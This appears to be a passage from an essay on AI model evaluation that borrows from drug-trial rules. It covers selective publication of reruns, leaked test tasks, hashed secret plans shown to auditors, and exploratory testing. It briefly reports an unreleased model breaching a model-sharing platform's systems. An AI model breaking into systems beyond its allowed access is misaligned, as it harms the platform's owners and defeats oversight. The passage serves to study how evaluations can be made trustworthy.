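A drug sponsor cannot repeat a trial on the same patients, but an AI developer can run an evaluation 20 times in private, register a plan and then publish the 21st run. A dated plan therefore offers little protection unless an outsider holds the tasks or sees the log of every run. Reruns also help outside checkers, because an institute with access to the model can repeat the whole test, or try elicitation methods that the developer left out, for far less than a second drug trial would cost.

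Tasks that a developer publishes in advance may also end up in a model's training data, and a detailed test for weapons skills could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report and showing them to an independent body that vouches for them. Zhang's hash is another partial solution. A developer could publish the hash of a secret plan before testing. Afterwards, the developer could show the plan to an auditor, who could confirm that nobody had changed it.

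An evaluation plan cannot cover abilities that nobody foresaw. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a list of tests written beforehand might well not have included that. Evaluators therefore need to run exploratory tests too. Under E9, exploratory results cannot prove that a drug works, and similarly an unplanned test should not be able to clear a model that failed the planned ones. But unplanned evidence of danger should be able to stop a release, just as doctors would not ignore an unexpected death in a trial because the analysis plan had not listed it.
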